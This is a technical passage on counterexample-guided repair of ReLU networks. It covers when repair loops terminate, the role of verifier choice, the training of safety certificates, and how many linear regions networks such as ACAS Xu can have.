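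However, a failed removal problem now proves only that no permitted parameters satisfy the specification with margin ε. A repair without the margin may still exist, as in the decoupled repair of N₁ from the section on frozen regions. There, the two output limits force the weight change Δ₂ to be exactly −0.2, so any positive margin makes the problem unsolvable. If repair can also change the output bias, there is room for a margin. For example, changing the output weight of h₂ to −0.5 and the output bias to −0.25 keeps the output between −0.75 and −0.5, inside the permitted range from −0.8 to −0.4.

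The bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs n. With K = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 101 for one input and about 10 billion for five.

### Dividing up the parameters instead

Kong and colleagues use a similar tolerance in a procedure that always terminates. The procedure checks whether there are parameters that satisfy a set of conditions for all inputs. The conditions may contain any functions that a computer can approximate numerically. Given a tolerance δ chosen by the user, the procedure either proves that no solution exists or reports that one exists once every condition is relaxed by δ. If both statements are true, it may give either answer.

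The procedure searches boxes of parameter values and never picks a single candidate to test. It starts with a box that contains all permitted values and uses each counterexample to cut away parts that cannot contain a solution. When this makes no more progress, it halves the box and continues with each half. It stops when it has discarded every box or reached one small enough to decide. Because the boxes keep shrinking, the procedure cannot approach a solution forever as the repair loop does.

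Kong and colleagues also have to prevent false counterexamples, since their solver is approximate. They use it to search for inputs that violate a condition by at least ε, where ε is smaller than δ, and they set the solver's error δ′ below ε. Any input it finds is then a real counterexample. If it finds none, no violation is larger than ε.

An answer that holds only after the requirement is relaxed would not prove that a network is safe. A user can avoid this problem by demanding a satisfaction value of at least δ instead of zero. Relaxing this condition by δ gives the original requirement, so a positive answer guarantees a valid repair. A negative answer proves that no permitted parameters satisfy the requirement with a margin of δ.

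The procedure scales poorly with the number of parameters. Halving the range of every parameter once produces 2^p boxes for p parameters, and the ACAS Xu networks have more than 13,000 parameters. Kong and colleagues test the procedure on global optimisation problems and on the search for Lyapunov functions, which have far fewer unknowns.

### Convex sets of valid parameters

A Lyapunov function certifies that a controlled system is stable. It assigns a positive number to every state except the desired resting state, and this number falls at each time step, so the system must approach rest. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) searches for such functions with a loop much like the repair loop. The loop's termination guarantee does not depend on the number of linear regions, although the controller is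 a ReLU network.

Let f(x) be the state that follows state x. In the simplest version, the Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that the loop has to find. The value falls at every step if

f(x)ᵀ P f(x) − xᵀ P x < 0

for every nonzero state x in the region of interest. For a fixed x, both x and f(x) are fixed vectors, so the left side is linear in the entries of P. Each state therefore allows the matrices on one side of a flat boundary and excludes those on the other side. The valid matrices are the ones that all states allow. They form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two valid matrices is also valid. The regions of f affect which boundaries there are, but the set is convex however many regions f has.

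At each step, the loop chooses as its candidate the analytic centre of the set of matrices consistent with all the counterexamples so far. This point is well away from every boundary of the set. If the verifier finds a state where V does not fall, that state adds a new boundary, which removes the candidate and, because the candidate was central, a substantial part of the remaining set.

Chen and colleagues use an existing theorem on cutting-plane methods to show that if the valid set contains a ball of radius ε, the loop finds a valid matrix in O(n³/ε²) steps, where n is the number of state variables. Here ε measures distance between matrices, not a margin on the output.

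The proof uses the sum of the negative logarithms of a point's distances from the boundaries. The analytic centre is the point where this sum is smallest. The middle of the valid ball is at least ε from every boundary, so after k counterexamples the sum at the analytic centre is at most about k·log(1/ε). The theorem also shows that this sum is at least proportional to (k/2)·log(k/n³). Both bounds can hold only while k is at most about n³/ε².

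In one test, a ReLU controller with three hidden layers of ten neurons steered a system with two state variables. The loop found a quadratic Lyapunov function after 10 rounds and about 10 seconds of solver time. Finding a more flexible, piecewise quadratic function took 5 rounds and 51 seconds, and that function certified stability over a larger set of states.

Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, extend the method to other systems that switch between modes. They note that the guarantee holds however the verifier finds counterexamples, even if it stops at the first one. In their example, a controller divided the state space into 211 regions. The loop took 4 rounds to prove that no quadratic Lyapunov function exists, 7 to prove that none exists in a somewhat larger class, and 14 to find one in a still larger class.

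The regions still affected the running time. Those 14 rounds took 73 minutes because the verifier used a yes-or-no variable for each of the 211 regions. An encoding with 64 such variables took 20 rounds but only about 6 minutes. A conventional method that works through all the regions and the transitions between them took 39 seconds.

The guarantee does not apply when no valid matrix exists. The loop can then stop only if the counterexamples happen to rule out every candidate, as they did in the two negative results above.

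### From certificates to repair

Chen and colleagues keep the network fixed and change only the certificate, so their theorem does not directly apply to repair. But the same convexity appears when repair changes only the last layer of a network, or a single layer of a decoupled network. If the output set is a polytope, each input then puts a few linear inequalities on the unknown parameters, so the valid parameters form a convex set.

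A volume argument could bound the number of failed candidates in a cutting-plane loop. A classical result in geometry is that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set removes at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its volume. Suppose the loop starts with a ball of radius R in p dimensions and the valid set contains a ball of radius r. No cut removes any of the valid ball, which makes up (r/R)^p of the initial volume, so there are at most about 2.2·p·ln(R/r) failed candidates. For the 255 parameters in the last layer of an ACAS Xu network and R/r = 1,000, this is about 3,800. The bound does not depend on how many key points the network has. Centres of gravity are hard to compute, which is one reason to use analytic centres in practice.

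Unlike the usual loop, this one ignores the objective J. Ordinary removal returns the permitted parameters with the lowest J. These often lie on the edge of the permitted set, so a new counterexample may exclude only a small part of it. In the three-neuron example, if repair searches only between t = ¼ and t = 2, the valid values are those from 1 to 2. A loop that always chooses the permitted value nearest to ¼ approaches 1 forever. The midpoint of the search range, 1.125, passes the first verification.

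Mutapcic and Boyd describe a way to keep the objective. Their method requires g to be concave in θ for every input, as it is in last-layer repair, and J to be convex. It also needs one set of parameters θₛ that satisfies the specification with some margin s everywhere, however expensive these parameters are. Suppose the loop's current parameters θ have a worst violation of v. The mixture

λθₛ + (1 − λ)θ, with λ = v/(v + s),

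satisfies the specification at every input, because its satisfaction value is at least λs − (1 − λ)v = 0. If the margin is 0.1 and the remaining violation is 0.01, θₛ makes up only a eleventh of the mixture. As the violation shrinks, the mixture's cost approaches that of θ, which is never more than the cost of the best repair. A user who accepts a slightly higher cost can therefore stop the loop early and still have a valid repair.

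### Why full retraining is not convex

When repair can change every layer, the average of two networks that meet the specification may violate it. In the three-neuron example, the network meets the specification when t is at most −1 or at least 1, but not when t is 0, the average of −1 and 1.

Any network with interchangeable hidden neurons can have the same problem. After its last-layer repair, N₁ has an output weight of −0.8 for h₂ and 1 for h₃. Swapping all the parameters of h₂ and h₃ leaves the function unchanged, so both versions are valid. Averaging the two versions' parameters gives two identical neurons, each with input weight 1, bias −0.5 and output weight 0.1. The output then rises from 0 to 0.2 on [0.5, 1.5], where the specification requires it to be between −0.8 and −0.4.

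A counterexample cannot provide a useful cutting plane here, because valid parameters may lie on both sides of any hyperplane through the current candidate. Discarding one side could remove every repair the loop might have found, or at least the optimal one.

The underlying cause is that a weight in one layer multiplies the outputs of the layer before, which themselves depend on other weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that this matters even without ReLUs. For networks of purely linear neurons, the standard verification problems can be solved in polynomial time if all parameters are known, but if each parameter may vary within a small range, deciding whether some combination of parameters and input produces an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem remains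 this hard even if the ranges narrow as the network grows.

### Deciding whether a repair exists

Even when the loop runs forever, another procedure can determine whether a repair exists. The question is whether there is a θ for which the output is permitted for every x in the input set. Its difficulty depends on which values θ may take.

Repair on a finite grid belongs to Σ₂ᴾ, a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In Σ₂ᴾ, the proof is a short proposal that no short objection defeats, and a computer must be able to check each objection quickly. For repair, the proposal is a list of new parameter values and an objection is a counterexample. In the repair loop, the removal step makes the proposal and the verification step looks for an objection.

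Completing a SKETCH program is a problem of the same form, and Solar-Lezama and colleagues note that it is complete for this class. In principle, a program could therefore translate any grid repair problem into a sketch of polynomial size and solve it with their loop, which always terminates.

If the parameters can be arbitrary real numbers, the problem belongs to ∃∀ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether some real values (here, the parameters) satisfy polynomial conditions for all choices of other real values (here, the input x). A ReLU can be written this way because y = max(0, z) means that either y = z and z ≥ 0, or y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The conditions would all be linear in x if the weights were fixed, but they are polynomial because the weights are unknowns too.

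Alfred Tarski proved in the middle of the twentieth century that an algorithm can decide every statement of this kind. It works by quantifier elimination, which replaces a condition about all x with an equivalent condition on θ alone. This can be done by hand for the three-neuron example, where the condition is

|x − t| ≥ ½·max(0, 1 − t) for every x between 0 and 1.

If t is between 0 and 1, the left side is zero at x = t, so the right side must also be zero, which happens only at t = 1. If t is above 1, the right side is zero and the condition always holds. If t is negative, the left side is smallest at x = 0, where the condition becomes −t ≥ ½(1 − t), or t ≤ −1. The condition therefore holds exactly when t ≤ −1 or t ≥ 1. The valid value nearest to ¼ is t = 1, which the loop approaches but never reaches.

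The same elimination is infeasible for networks of practical size. Kong and colleagues note that cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a well-known method for it, has doubly exponential complexity and cannot handle functions such as exponentials and logarithms. The second limitation prevents the method from minimising an objective such as cross-entropy, which contains logarithms, but it does not affect whether a ReLU network has a repair.

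The grid problem and the real-number problem can also have different answers. The decoupled repair of N₁ requires Δ₂ to be exactly −0.2, which no finite binary fraction equals. A repair therefore exists over the real numbers but not on a grid of floating-point numbers, and rounding the exact solution breaks one of the two limits. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* recommends that repair tools state which problem they solve.

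## Which counterexample the verifier returns

The termination proofs for linear models and frozen regions assume an optimal verifier, whose counterexamples come from a fixed list of vertices. In the conference talk on their paper, Boetius and colleagues point out that most available verifiers return arbitrary counterexamples. Stopping at the first violation saves time, because an optimal verifier has to keep searching until it has ruled out anything worse. But the repair loop can then run forever, even on a linear model whose input set has only two vertices.

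### A linear model that the loop never repairs

Boetius and colleagues prove this with the model θ − x, where x lies between 0 and 1 and θ is the only parameter. The specification requires the output to be at least zero, and the repair minimizes J = |θ|. The output is lowest at x = 1, so the specification holds exactly when θ ≥ 1, and the best repair is θ = 1.

Removing a counterexample x means raising θ to at least x. Since J favours values near zero, θ always becomes the largest counterexample found so far. An optimal verifier returns x = 1 in the first round, so removing it sets θ to 1 and the second verification succeeds.

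Now suppose that an early-exit verifier returns ½ − 1/(N + 2) as its Nth counterexample.

| Round | θ | Counterexample | Satisfaction value there | Lowest satisfaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/12 | −5/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | −1/20 | −3/4 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | −1/30 | −7/10 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5/14 | −1/42 | −2/3 |

Each point is larger than the one before, so each is a counterexample when the verifier returns it. But all of them are below ½, so θ approaches ½ and never gets near 1.

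This failure is worse than that of the three-neuron network, whose worst violation shrank towards zero. Here the worst violation is always larger than ½, while the violations the verifier reports become tiny, with the 99th smaller than 0.0001. A user who stopped the loop there because the reported violations looked negligible would have a badly unsafe model.

Boetius and colleagues chose the sequence to keep the loop from terminating, and no real verifier would follow it. But the loop can also run forever under more natural rules. If the verifier always returns the midpoint of the violating inputs, θ takes the values ½, ¾, ⅞, ..., approaching 1 without reaching it. If it picks a violating input at random, the loop also runs forever with probability one, assuming exact arithmetic.

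According to the paper's summary table, early-exit verifiers give no termination guarantee for any model or specification. This is true only if no further conditions are imposed. For example, a margin limits the number of counterexamples, whichever ones the verifier returns, as long as the networks' slopes stay bounded.

### Replacing a violation by a vertex

When the regions are frozen, the finite argument works again if the verifier adds one step that takes little computation. Suppose the verifier returns an input x with a negative satisfaction value, and g is affine on the linear region that contains x. As in the proof for linear models, g(θ, x) is then a weighted average of the values of g at the region's vertices. Since this average is negative, g must be negative at one or more of the vertices, and the verifier can return such a vertex as the counterexample instead of x.

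The verifier can find the vertex with one linear program, which minimises g over the region while keeping the activation pattern of x fixed. It can skip the search through the other regions that makes optimal verification computationally intensive. For a linear model on a box, the verifier doesn't even need the linear program, because it can move each input variable to whichever limit lowers the satisfaction value. In the example above, every violation leads to x = 1, and the loop stops in the second round.

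The limit of K + 1 rounds for K vertices then holds again. The current parameters satisfy the specification at every vertex returned earlier, so a violated vertex must be new. The original argument required the verifier to return the worst violation, but any violated vertex is enough.

The replacement also works if g is concave on each region, as it is when the output must satisfy several linear limits at once. It can fail when the output only has to satisfy one of several limits. Suppose the output equals x on the region [0, 1] and must be either at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The input 0.5 violates this requirement, but the vertices 0 and 1 both satisfy it. The violating inputs form an interval inside the region, and retraining can move the ends of that interval even if the region stays where it is.

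One standard safety property for ACAS Xu has this form, since it requires at least one of four scores to be as high as a fifth. To use the vertex argument, a user would first have to decide which alternative applies at each input, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did when they repaired an ACAS Xu network.

### Why a better choice does not help when regions move

If retraining moves the regions, every round with a violation still has a violated vertex, but the vertices no longer come from a fixed list. The loop on the three-neuron network ran forever even though its verifier returned the most violated vertex each time.

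No choice of counterexamples would have stopped that loop. The network meets its specification only if t is at least 1 or at most −1, and removal returns the permitted value of t nearest to ¼. When t is between −1 and 1, the satisfaction value at x = 1 is (1 − t) − ½(1 − t), which is positive, so every counterexample is smaller than 1.

If x is the largest counterexample in a finite list, setting t to (1 + 2x)/3 removes every counterexample in the list. This value is below 1, so it is less than ¾ away from ¼. Removal returns the value of t closest to ¼ that removes them all, so the value it returns is also less than ¾ away and lies between −½ and 1. Every such value violates the specification, so the loop continues whether the verifier returns vertices, worst violations or any finite number of points at once.

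The loop for θ − x ends immediately if the verifier returns the right counterexample. No choice of counterexamples ends the loop for the three-neuron network, because no finite set of constraints forces t up to 1.

### Optimal and early-exit verifiers compared

Boetius and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in practice. They modified the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found a worst one, then repaired four kinds of ReLU network with each version.

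| Repairs | Network | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on MNIST | A convolutional layer with 8 filters, then a hidden layer of 80 neurons | Changing any pixel by up to 0.03 must not change the label of 25 chosen images |
| 34 on ACAS Xu | 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons | "Clear of conflict" must not be the least recommended advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow |
| 100 on CollisionDetection | 6 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons | Changing any input variable by up to 0.05 must not change the prediction for 10 chosen inputs |
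| 50 on database indexes | 1 input, two hidden layers of 16 neurons | The predicted block of keys must be at most one away from the true block |

CollisionDetection networks predict whether two moving particles will collide. The index networks are those that pick a linear model for each key, not the linear models themselves.

The next table gives the share of repairs in which each version of the verifier needed fewer rounds or less time. The percentages come from the conference talk. The remaining repairs were ties or failed with both versions. Running times within 30 seconds of each other count as ties.

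| Repairs | Fewer rounds: optimal | Fewer rounds: early-exit | Less time: optimal | Less time: early-exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 79% | 18% | 0% | 97% |
| MNIST | 56% | 20% | 6% | 86% |
| CollisionDetection | 56% | 28% | 9% | 10% |
| Database indexes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the two larger kinds of network, using the worst violations usually reduced the number of rounds, but finding them took more time than the fewer rounds saved. The advantage in rounds on ACAS Xu is probably even clearer than it appears in the table. The optimal verifier ran out of time on 6 of the 34 networks, or 18%, which is also the share on which the early-exit verifier "needed fewer rounds". These are probably the same networks, so the optimal verifier apparently never needed more rounds on the networks that both versions repaired.

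Repair succeeded in every MNIST and ACAS Xu case with the early-exit verifier, but in 96% of the MNIST cases and about 82% of the ACAS Xu cases with the optimal one. The success rates were the same for both verifiers on the index repairs (92%) and the CollisionDetection repairs (90%). The choice of verifier hardly affected the quality of the repaired networks, whose median accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

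Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of non-termination with either version. The failed repairs either hit the time limit of one or three hours or reached a removal problem that the training method could not solve. None took an exceptionally large number of rounds.

These results are good evidence that early-exit verifiers are practical, but weak evidence about termination. A completed run proves that one repaired network is safe, but we can't infer from it that repair would terminate on another network. A run that hits the time limit might have finished in the next round, or might never have finished.

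The experiments also differ from the loop in the non-termination proof because their removal step required a satisfaction value of at least 0.0001 instead of zero. With this margin, the harmful sequence for θ − x ends after 98 counterexamples. The verifier in the proof then returns x = 1, and the loop stops in round 100. Boetius and colleagues suggest that a finer classification of verifiers might explain why loops with early-exit verifiers terminate in practice.

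They also tried starting the loop with a falsifier. Once the falsifier found no more counterexamples, the loop switched to the early-exit verifier, often for several more rounds. On MNIST, starting with a gradient-based falsifier called BIM was the fastest method in 70% of repairs. BIM was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and sometimes found larger violations.

BIM found almost no counterexamples on ACAS Xu. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, found them about ten times as fast as the verifier. SpecAttack reduced the number of rounds in many cases but increased it in others, and it sometimes made the final verification slower.

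### Loops that train safety certificates

Control engineers use the same kind of loop to train certificates, such as barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions. Each counterexample is a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions, and the loop adds it to the training samples. This training has no original network to preserve, so the comparison with repair is indirect. But recent papers on certificates report how many rounds their loops took, which papers on repair often leave out.

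*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) tests FOSSIL, a tool built on this loop, on 13 control problems with ten random starting networks for each. The average number of rounds ranged from 1 to 17.4 across the problems and was highest for a linear system with eight state variables, where two of the ten runs failed. Three runs failed on the six-variable version of that system and one on another problem. A second tool, SynNBC, averaged between one and about six rounds on the five problems it could handle.

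These certificates must be differentiable, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks. Having finitely many linear regions is therefore unlikely to be why such loops usually stop after a few rounds.

A time limit can stop a loop that has no proof of termination. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025) stop their loop at a preset time and count the run as a failure if it has found no valid certificate. They report two successful runs, which took about 8 and 12 minutes. Their certificates are quadratic polynomials, and they use a ReLU network only as a controller during training.

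Two other parts of their method could run forever. The training step restarts with new parameters whenever it leaves the conditions unsatisfied at any sampled state, and nothing limits the number of restarts. The verifier divides the state space into smaller and smaller boxes, so it needs a minimum box size to guarantee that it stops.

When the verifier reaches the minimum box size, it returns the centre of the box as a possible counterexample. It may therefore reject a valid certificate, but it never accepts an invalid one. Shakhesi and colleagues say that this does not affect the loop as a whole, because later rounds can use smaller boxes. Smaller boxes may be necessary, because if the certificate already meets its conditions at the returned state, retraining has nothing to correct and the next verification can return the same state.

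### Returning whole violating regions

A single counterexample gives the training step little information about the violations around it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for whole boxes of violating states. The certificate, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, marks a set of safe states that the system never leaves under a given controller. Training can change all of the network's parameters, so its linear regions can move.

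The method finds the boxes by training many randomised decision trees to separate violating states from the rest. It keeps boxes that together cover a chosen share of the violating volume with high confidence. It then samples states from these boxes, discards any that are not violations, and trains on the others. An exact verifier runs only when this search has found nothing for a set number of steps. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training resumes.

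Clement and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that uses gradients to search for individual points. They averaged the number of calls to the exact verifier over three random starting networks.

| Task | State variables | Calls with point search | Calls with box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Cart pole | 4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
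| Model racing car | 4 | Timed out | 6.3 |

Box search also took less time on every task. For the cart pole, a pole balancing on a moving cart, the average time fell from 139 minutes to 33. The certified set there shrank slightly, from 45.9% to 45.0% of the truly safe states, because boxes fit the curved boundary of the violations poorly. For the robot arm, the certified share rose from 49% to 70%.

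In a separate test, Clement and colleagues replaced the boxes with uniform random sampling. Random sampling produced no certificate for the robot arm within the limit of 5,000 training steps, while box search produced one after about 2,100.

Clement and colleagues do not claim that their method always terminates. If it reaches its maximum number of training steps, it returns a network without a certificate.

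Repair of the three-neuron network would not terminate even if the verifier returned a whole region. At t = ¼, the violating inputs run from 0 up to 5/8. If removal had to satisfy the requirement on this whole interval, it would raise t to ¾ instead of ½. The next violating interval would run from 5/8 to 7/8, and satisfying the requirement there would raise t to 11/12. The distance from t to 1 would shrink by two thirds in each round instead of one third, but it would never reach zero. The worst violation would fall below 0.0001 after 8 removals instead of 21.

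### Training on the verifier's bounds

Some researchers now train on what the verifier can prove about a whole set of inputs, instead of on the counterexamples it returns. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), this is because training on counterexamples typically needs a specially designed starting point, and the resulting network may be hard to verify.

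Their alternative, certified training, uses a verifier that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the satisfaction value over a box of inputs. This bound is differentiable with respect to the network's parameters, so gradient descent can raise it directly. If the bound is positive on every box, no counterexample exists. If training cannot raise the bound above zero on a box, the method splits that box, because bounds are tighter on smaller boxes. Training can also keep a penalty for individual counterexamples.

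On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the verifier took a fifth as long on a model trained this way as on one trained on counterexamples. Li and colleagues present this as a practical improvement and give no theorem about termination.

Bounds can succeed where counterexamples fail, because a bound follows the kink as it moves. On the three-neuron network, the exact bound is −½(1 − t). Gradient descent on this bound with a step size of 0.1 increases t by 0.05 per step, so t goes from ¼ to 1 in 15 steps.

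Kranzlmüller and colleagues don't use the loop. Their certificates must meet three conditions, one of which is that the output is positive for every unsafe state. Their program computes an interval that is certain to contain the outputs for all unsafe states, and the training loss penalises the lower end of this interval until it is above zero. The loss has similar terms for the other two conditions. A total loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid, so no separate verification is necessary.

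This method found a certificate in all ten runs on each of the 13 problems, using a network and settings chosen for each problem. On the eight-variable system, it took 1 second on average, compared with 47.7 seconds for FOSSIL. On a problem with exponential dynamics, however, it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1.

Success depended on the settings. On the same exponential problem, a certificate consisting of a single linear layer failed in every run within the 10,000-epoch training limit. Several other combinations of network and settings succeeded in only 20% to 60% of runs. Kranzlmüller and colleagues prove that a loss of zero guarantees safety, but they do not prove that training ever reaches it. They also calculate how the computation needed for one training step grows with the size of the network.

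## How large the finite number is

When the linear regions are frozen and the verifier returns vertices, the repair loop stops after at most K + 1 verifications, where K is the number of vertices. This guarantee helps only if the loop can run that many verifications, and K can be enormous. A network with 40 neurons can have more than a million vertices, and one the size of ACAS Xu can have more linear regions than any computer could list. Real networks have far fewer, and the loop may need only a tiny fraction of the verifications the bound allows, although in some cases it needs all of them.

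### Doubling the regions with every layer

The tent map is the function

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

Two ReLU neurons can compute the tent map on [0, 1]. The map has two linear pieces, rising from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falling back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1.

Suppose a second layer applies T to the output of the first. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first layer's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second layer traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first layer's output falls back to 0 and the second layer traces another tent, which makes four linear pieces in total. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, because every existing piece covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

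The tent map composed L times, T_L, has 2^L linear pieces on [0, 1]. Its vertices are at the multiples of 1/2^L, where its value alternates between 0 and 1. With 20 layers, 40 neurons give 1,048,576 pieces and 1,048,577 vertices. In a single layer, the same 40 neurons would give at most 41 pieces, because each neuron would switch on or off at only one point.

The tent map does not have the most regions possible with 40 neurons. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the maximum number of regions for a network with one input and at least three neurons in every layer is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1), where nᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i. With twelve layers of three neurons and one layer of four, 40 neurons can produce 4¹² × 5 = 83,886,080 regions.

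### The maximum for a network the size of ACAS Xu

In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues extend this folding to several inputs. In every layer except the last, they divide the neurons into equal groups, one for each input. A group of p neurons folds its input p times, as the two neurons of the tent map fold theirs twice.

ACAS Xu has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so each group has ten neurons. One layer cuts the five-dimensional unit cube into 10⁵ small cubes and stretches each over the whole cube. After five layers, the input space contains (10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵ small copies of the cube.

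The sixth layer cuts the cube with 50 flat boundaries. By a theorem that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975, m flat boundaries divide d-dimensional space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j boundaries out of m. For 50 boundaries in five dimensions, this is 2,369,936. Every copy of the cube contains all these regions, so the network has 10²⁵ × 2,369,936, or about 2.4 × 10³¹, linear regions. Serra and colleagues improve the construction so that ten neurons fold an input eleven times, which raises the number to about 2.6 × 10³².

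Adding the layers one at a time gives an upper bound on the number of regions. Within each region created by the earlier layers, the input to each neuron of the next layer is affine, so the neuron's boundary there is flat. By Zaslavsky's theorem, 50 such neurons divide the region into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. Six layers therefore give at most 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸, regions.

Serra and colleagues refine this bound by counting how many neurons are on. If only three neurons in a layer are on, the layer's output varies in at most three dimensions, so later layers can't cut the region into as many pieces. This matters for networks with narrow layers, but it doesn't change the bound for ACAS Xu, because the worst case leaves at least 45 neurons on in every layer.

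The maximum number of linear regions for this architecture is therefore between 10³¹ and 10³⁹. Both figures are far below the number of conceivable activation patterns, 2³⁰⁰ or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, because no five-dimensional input can produce most combinations of on and off units.

A single layer of 300 ReLU neurons that reads a 784-pixel image can have 2³⁰⁰ linear regions, one for every combination of active and inactive neurons, because it has more inputs than neurons. A network therefore doesn't need depth to have exponentially many regions. Serra and colleagues prove that when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, one wide layer can produce more regions than several layers with the same total number of neurons.

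### How many regions typical networks have

These maxima require carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that, for networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of depth.

A neuron can create many boundaries along a line only if its input crosses zero many times. This requires either very large weights or closely coordinated weights, as in the tent map, and random weights rarely meet either condition.

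Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on MNIST digits and counted the regions along lines through the 784-dimensional input space. Before training, the count was close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training and then rose, but stayed near its starting value throughout.

Even along a single line, the typical number of regions is far below the maximum. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) compares exact counts along lines with the product formula above. For one of its architectures, which has five layers of 32 neurons, the formula allows 33⁵ = 39,135,393 regions, while Hanin and Rolnick's result suggests about 160.

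For networks with several inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) estimates that the average number of regions over the whole input space is at most roughly Nⁿ/n!, where N is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. For ACAS Xu, this is 300⁵/5!, or about 2 × 10¹⁰.

That is about what a single layer of 300 neurons would produce. In five dimensions, such a layer has at most 19.9 billion regions and 19.6 billion vertices. The two numbers are close because five boundaries normally cross at a vertex, so each vertex touches 2⁵ = 32 regions, and an average region has about 32 vertices. Estimates of the number of regions therefore also indicate the size of K.

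The estimate is a heuristic. The related theorem covers only averages over random weights, and it assumes limits on the neurons' gradients and on how tightly the biases cluster. Training could break these limits. But in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the number of regions in two-dimensional slices began near N²/2, as the formula predicts, and changed little over 20 passes through the training data. It also stayed near its initial value when they trained networks to memorise random data.

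### Can small weight changes destroy the regions?

Hanin and Rolnick also argue that extreme constructions are fragile. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network similar to the repeated tent map, and this removes most of its linear pieces.

Montúfar and colleagues point out that networks with very many regions are not isolated exceptions. Every region in their count has positive volume, so a small enough change to the parameters cannot remove any of them. This is compatible with the previous claim because the change may have to be extremely small. The pieces of the 20-layer tent map are less than a millionth of a unit wide, so noise of 0.1 is far too large for this guarantee to apply.

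But not every change of about this size removes most of the regions. Suppose each layer computes

1.9·max(0, x) − 3.8·max(0, x − ½)

instead of the tent map. After 20 layers, the slope is 1.9²⁰ or −1.9²⁰ everywhere, which is about 376,000 in size, but the output stays between 0 and 1. A line that steep leaves this range within 1/376,000 of a unit, so the function must still have at least 375,000 pieces. Repair changes weights for a purpose, not at random, so the evidence from random noise does not guarantee that a repaired network will have few regions.

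### Exact counts

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) reports how many pieces its exact method produces for real ACAS Xu networks. The method starts with the whole input box and splits it whenever a neuron could be either on or off, so that each final piece has one activation pattern. On the input box for the "clear of conflict" requirement, which Boetius and colleagues also use in their repairs, the networks with listed counts had between 114,155 and 679,523 pieces. The method did not finish within 48 hours on one other network, so the largest count may be higher.

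| Count for the ACAS Xu architecture | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Conceivable activation patterns | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper bound on linear regions | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| Regions in Montúfar and colleagues' construction | 2.4 × 10³¹ |
| Estimate for a typical network | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Pieces counted in one requirement's input box | 1.1 × 10⁵ to 6.8 × 10⁵ |

The last row covers only part of the input space, so it does not directly test the estimate above it. But it is the most relevant row for repair, because the verifier searches only the input box. If there are about as many vertices as pieces in that box, a loop with frozen regions could need up to about 680,000 verifications, which would take more than a year at one per minute.

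Serra and colleagues counted regions in much smaller networks, which classify MNIST digits with 22 neurons in two hidden layers. They trained ten networks for each way of dividing the neurons between the layers and used a mixed-integer program to count every region containing inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1. A narrow first layer reduced the count more than a narrow second layer, as it does in their upper bound.

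More recent work supports the view that trained networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that trained networks typically have fewer regions than the theoretical bounds allow, and that many neighbouring regions have similar affine functions. For networks with one hidden layer, *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that training can leave far fewer occupied activation patterns than the estimate for random weights, which grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

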